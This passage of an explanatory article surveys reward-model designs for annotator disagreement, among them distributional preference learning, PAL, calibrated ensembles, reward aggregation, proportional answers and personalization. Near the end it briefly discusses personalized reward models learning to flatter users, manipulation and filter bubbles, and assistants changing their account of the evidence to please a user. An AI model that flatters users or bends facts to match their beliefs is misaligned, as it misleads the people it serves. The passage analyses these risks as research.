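Random clicking alone wouldn't change which answer a reward model ranks first. If a fifth of annotators click at random, every Borda count moves a fifth of the way towards one half, so the order stays the same. In the earlier example, C's count falls from 0.625 to 0.6. Inconsistent annotators do more damage if they also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The way consistency is measured may partly explain this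 pattern, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent. The researchers haven't yet tested whether removing these annotators produces a better reward model.

Asking people twice won't reveal every problem with their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators may understand "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. If each applies their own meaning consistently, their disagreement will look like a stable difference in values, even if they want the same things from an assistant and differ only in how they use the word. In that case, developers should rewrite the instructions before considering a different assistant for each group.

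## Reward models that keep people's differences

In the example with four answers, half the annotators ranked them A, C, D, B and the other half B, C, D, A. Suppose A is a short answer, B a long one, C a medium-length one, and D a clumsier version of C. A standard reward model gives C the highest score, and an assistant trained on it hardly ever writes the short answer that one half likes most or the long answer that the other half likes most.

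A small change would be to make the gap between two answers' scores reflect how closely people were split. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that developers usually train on majority labels, which hide how close a vote was. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a share p of people prefer one answer, the matching gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), or 0.2 for 55%, 1.1 for 75% and 2.9 for 95%. A reward model trained on these shares can learn the gaps, but training an assistant on its scores then magnifies them. If the assistant originally writes two answers equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 turns a 55-45 split among people into an 88-12 split in the assistant's answers.

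Four other designs change what the reward model learns:

| Design | Data it needs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | A range of scores for each answer |
| Ideal points | Comparisons that record who made them | A score for each answer and person |
| Pairwise calibration | Several people's votes on each pair | A few reward models, each with a weight |
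| Reward aggregation | Comparisons that record who made them | One score, combined by a stated rule |

### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context, such as differences between annotators. In one version, the reward model gives each answer a bell curve of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If we draw one score for each of two answers, the first wins with probability

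Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Another version divides each answer's probability among fixed scores, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and counts a tie as half a win.

This second version can fit the four-answer example perfectly, which no single set of scores can do. It could score C at 7 and D at 6, and give A and B each a 50% chance of scoring 10 and a 50% chance of scoring 0. C then always beats D, and every other pair splits evenly.

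The method detects the disagreement about A only because annotators also compared A with C and D. If they had seen only A and B, any spread of scores would fit an even split. The model also draws the scores for A and B independently, so it doesn't learn that the people who love one dislike the other. A developer can't rely on the average scores either, because putting C at 3 and D at 2 would fit the comparisons just as well but would move C from above A's average of 5 to below it.

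Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest judging an answer by the low end of its range of scores, such as the score it falls below only 1% of the time. That score is 0 for A and B and 7 (or 3) for C, so C ranks highest under this cautious rule.

They tested the method on the Anthropic data that combined judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. When the method represented each answer's scores as a bell curve, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected conflicting standards in the combined data, although nobody had labelled them. However, those standards came from two sets of instructions, not from two groups of people with different values.

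The cautious rule also made the reward models safer. On the prompts designed to trick chatbots, the standard model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32.1% of the time when judged by its average scores, but 13.4% of the time under the cautious rule. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the standard model's.

### A place in a shared space for each person

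If the data record who made each comparison, a reward model can learn about individuals. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place answers and people in the same space. Each person has an ideal point, a, and prefers answers close to it. The chance that the person prefers answer x to answer y rises with

|y − a|² − |x − a|².

Learning a separate ideal point for each person would take a lot of data, so PAL assumes a small number of types. Each type has its own point, and a person's ideal point is a weighted average of these. The model learns the space and the types from everyone's comparisons, and uses a single person's comparisons only to learn that person's weights. Another version lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since someone may want short code but long explanations.

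In the example, let one axis be length and the other clumsiness, with A at (0, 0), C at (5, 0), D at (5, 2) and B at (10, 0). For someone whose ideal is A, the squared distances to A, C, D and B are 0, 25, 29 and 100, which ranks them correctly. For someone whose ideal is B, A and B swap places. PAL can therefore recommend the short answer to half the people and the long one to the other half.

A new user has no weights yet. Chen and colleagues suggest starting at the average of all known users, which in this example is (5, 0), where C is. The system therefore starts with a guess that matches none of its known users and adjusts it as the new user makes choices.

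On summaries of Reddit posts, PAL predicted 92.8% of the choices of people in its training data. For new people, it predicted 91.6% after seeing ten comparisons from each person. Standard DPO predicted 58.9% and 55.4%, respectively. But the preferences were artificial. One group always chose the longer summary and the other always chose the shorter, so two types could describe everyone.

On real people's choices between AI-generated images, PAL was also slightly more accurate than the best earlier model (70.5% against 68.0%). Chen and colleagues found that PAL beat earlier models even with a single type, so this result doesn't show that modelling differences between people helps. They suspect that strict instructions made the annotators' choices too uniform. When they added colour filters to the images and gave simulated groups opposite tastes in colour, PAL reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for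 a model with one set of preferences.

PAL also can't represent anyone whose preferences fall outside the range of its types. If the types represent preferences for short and long answers, every mixture of them represents a preference for something in between, so no mixture fits someone who wants a single word or a diagram.

### A few models that vote like the annotators

Halpern and colleagues train a small ensemble of reward models, each with a weight, without tracking individual annotators. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the share of the weight held by models that score one answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer that answer. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, models with 70% of the weight should score it higher.

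A small ensemble can approximate the population's preferences. Suppose a share p of the population prefers the first response in a pair. If we copied the preferences of k people picked at random, the average squared error in estimating p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the size an ensemble needs depends on the error allowed and not on the size of the population.

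In the example, two equally weighted models are enough. One ranks the answers A, C, D, B and the other B, C, D, A, like the two groups of people. But a pair with the rankings A, B, C, D and C, D, B, A fits the votes just as well, including the unanimous preference for C over D. Nobody holds either of these rankings, and the second puts C first, which is nobody's first choice. A pair of models can therefore be perfectly calibrated even though each one combines different people's preferences and matches no real person. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching everyone's favourites would require richer data, such as full rankings.

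The first model in the ensemble is trained on the shares of votes. Each later model is trained on the errors that remain, and the weights are adjusted after each addition. The method was tested on four datasets, three of them with human annotators. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error than the best possible single model that always picks one answer as the winner. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

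This is an easy standard to beat when people are divided. If a share p of annotators chose the more popular answer, always picking that answer has a squared error of (1 − p)², while predicting an even split has an error of (p − ½)². The first error exceeds the second by ¾ − p, so predicting an even split is better on average whenever the average majority is below 75%. It was 63% in MultiPref, one of the human datasets. An ensemble made of any model and its exact opposite would always predict an even split, and would beat the single-model limit there without having learned anything about people's preferences. The result for the Reddit summaries is better evidence because the average majority there was 84%, so an ensemble has to learn something about those preferences to beat the limit.

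### Separate rewards and a rule for combining them

A developer who wants one score for everyone can still choose how to combine people's preferences. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward function for each person and combine the N scores for an answer, r₁ to r_N, with the formula

(1/α) ln[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N].

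As α approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. Positive values of α give more weight to the people who like the answer most, and negative values give more weight to those who like it least. As α becomes more negative, the result approaches a rule known as max-min, in which only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose everyone in the example values their favourite at 10, C at 4, D at 3 and their least favourite at 0:

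| α | Score of A or B | Score of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large and positive | 10 | 4 | A or B |
| 0 (the average) | 5 | 4 | A or B |
| −0.1 | 3.8 | 4 | C |
| Very large and negative (max-min) | 0 | 4 | C |

The Borda count chooses C without anyone having decided how much the worst-off should matter. Here the developer has to make that decision openly.

The worst-off rule, max-min, compares scores between people, but people's choices reveal only the differences between each person's own scores. If we add 100 to every score of the people who like short answers, their predicted choices stay the same, but the other group is always worst off, so max-min chooses B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data. A developer can use max-min by fixing the scales,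 such as by setting everyone's least favourite answer to 0, but the result depends on that convention.

Favouring the worst-off can also reward exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators divide 100% between two answers, and the system takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. Everyone but one person says 20% and 80%, while the last person says 60% and 40%. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the result is 33% and 67%. If the last person instead claims 87% and 13%, the result is about 60% and 40%, which is what that person wanted, however many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the effect of their answers on everyone else, which would make honesty the best strategy. They suggest that a regulator could do this through taxes, or a company through its payments to annotators.

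### Why direct training discards disagreement

Averaging people's rewards requires a separate reward model for each type of person. DPO needs no reward model, so it would take less compute if it could learn the average too. Shirali and colleagues show that it can if one person of each type judges every pair of responses, but their method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

Suppose one type of person values answer x 3 points more than y, and another values it 1 point less, so x is better by 1 point on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first type chooses x 95.3% of the time and the second 26.9%. Both choose x 25.6% of the time and both choose y 3.5% of the time, a ratio of 7.4, or e². The exponent is the sum of the two value differences, 3 − 1 = 2, which is twice the average difference. The unanimous choices therefore show which answer is better on average, but the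 method discards the 71% of cases where the two types disagree.

The loss is greater when people feel strongly. With the values in the table above, the two groups would agree about A and B only once in about 11,000 comparisons.

A direct method is consistent if, given enough data, it finds the best assistant for the average user. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any consistent direct method must ignore every pair of answers on which people disagree. A method that learns from the disagreements will settle on the wrong assistant, however much data it has. The theorem assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and it covers only methods that use no information about an answer except the probabilities that the assistant and the original model give it.

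In the experiment with simulated people who preferred long, short or medium-length text, training on unanimous choices helped both the reward model and DPO. With DPO, the share of pairs that the assistant ranked correctly rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types of people agreed, so the result doesn't include any loss in accuracy from discarding data.

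Developers can get around the theorem by training a reward model for each type of person, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the comparisons based on the average. DPO can then learn from every pair. This method requires knowing people's types and paying to train the extra models.

### Who gets which answer

Even a perfect model of people's differences doesn't determine what an assistant should write. Halpern and colleagues adapt three kinds of pluralism from work by Sorensen and colleagues. Under Overton pluralism, the assistant presents a range of reasonable answers, such as a short answer followed by the details. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts the point of view that suits the user. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each kind of answer as often as people prefer it.

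Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that how often a model gives each answer should reflect the share of people who prefer it. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, standard training without a penalty for changing the model produces that answer every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the outcome. They instead require the probability of each answer to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also limit how much a group can raise the probability of its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences, and this limit depends on the group's size.

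The most exact way to do this would be to pick a person at random each time and give that person's favourite answer. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can do this using only comparisons between pairs, because populations with different favourites can produce the same votes. In the example with A, B, C and D, half the people could rank B first, or half could rank C first, and the votes would be the same. But the votes do show that D can't be anyone's favourite and that no answer can be the favourite of more than half. Kim and colleagues use limits of this kind to choose the probabilities.

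Proportional answers can serve individuals badly. If the assistant writes A half the time and B half the time, each person gets their favourite answer half the time and their least favourite the other half. With the values above, each person's average is 5, so always getting C would be better for everyone only if everyone valued C above 5. Drawing answers at random makes more sense for stories or pictures, where variety is valuable in itself, than for the length of an explanation, which the assistant can ask about.

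### Feedback from 1,095 people

Much of the evidence for these designs comes from simulated preferences. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead used real ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings and used GPT-4o mini to score the models' answers.

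Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants. These differences carried over into models trained on the ratings, but the effects were small. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035, while training on everyone's ratings lowered it by 0.242 compared with no training. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'.

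How the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more than whose ratings they used:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
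| Only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that keeping it makes models safer. Keeping every rating did much better than majority voting, but averaging the ratings did about as well, even though an average hides who disagreed and how. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from finer information about how toxic an answer is. Majority voting, which can discard that information, did little better than using one person's rating.

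The training sets also differed in size. The study had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, and people fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, or roughly 260, so the poor result for full agreement may come largely from a lack of data. The study also used one AI judge to measure whether models became less toxic, and did not measure whether the participants found their own views better represented.

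### A model for each person

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training models for an average user. A doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same illness. For someone with unusual preferences about formality, detail and tone, such training produces an assistant that gets all three wrong. Gârbacea claims that adapting to such people would help them without making the assistant worse for anyone else, and cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

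The claim that nobody loses holds only if the system learns people's preferences accurately. Suppose people's ideal answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words around the average, and a single rating reveals a person's ideal with an error of 150 words. The error from averaging n ratings is 150/√n, so a person's own ratings are a better guide than the population average only when there are more than nine of them. This is a practical risk, as shown by the digital twins that predicted people less accurately than the mean answer did. A system can reduce it by starting from the average and moving away gradually, as PAL does.

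Gârbacea answers the objection about data by arguing that systems can learn from a few well-chosen questions. The cost of computing is also falling, since one graphics processor can already serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a shared model. Privacy is harder to protect, because a system may be able to infer someone's politics, health or sexual orientation from apparently harmless preferences, even if it never asks about them.

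Training a reward model on one person's ratings could also encourage flattery. If someone gives high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model will learn to favour agreement. Pooling ratings from people with opposite opinions partly cancels this effect, but a personal model has only one person's ratings. Gârbacea warns of manipulation and filter bubbles, and also that a personalized assistant could make users so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them. If everyone's assistant catered to their existing beliefs, people would also have fewer shared facts to argue about.

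Gârbacea replies that pooled training has a similar drawback, citing a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The study is a reason to worry about today's assistants, but it doesn't show that personalized ones would leave people's opinions more independent. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which users can see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them, and the system still exposes them to other views.

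Training one model per group would need less data about each person, but members of a group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. Disagreement among women was therefore 62% of what chance would produce. A model of "what women think" would average over people who differ almost as much as the whole population does, and it might match none of them.

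### Decisions that need one answer

Gârbacea would let users choose an assistant's tone, format and level of detail, and would require safeguards for sensitive topics and vulnerable people. Facts, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others should stay the same for everyone. An assistant shouldn't change its account of the evidence for a user who prefers to hear that a vaccine is dangerous, or learn to help a user who wants to harm someone else.

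Some decisions have one outcome for everyone, such as whether a platform removes a post or whether an insurer has to pay. For these, a model of people's differences can show who would object and how strongly, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

Style isn't always clearly separate from substance. A shorter answer about a medicine may leave out a warning, though Gârbacea counts length among the things clearly appropriate to personalize. An assistant could let users choose how much explanation they get while always including the warning. Contested moral questions are harder to divide into what users can choose and what stays fixed. For these, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the population's split, though they note that the framing of even a neutral answer can favour one side.
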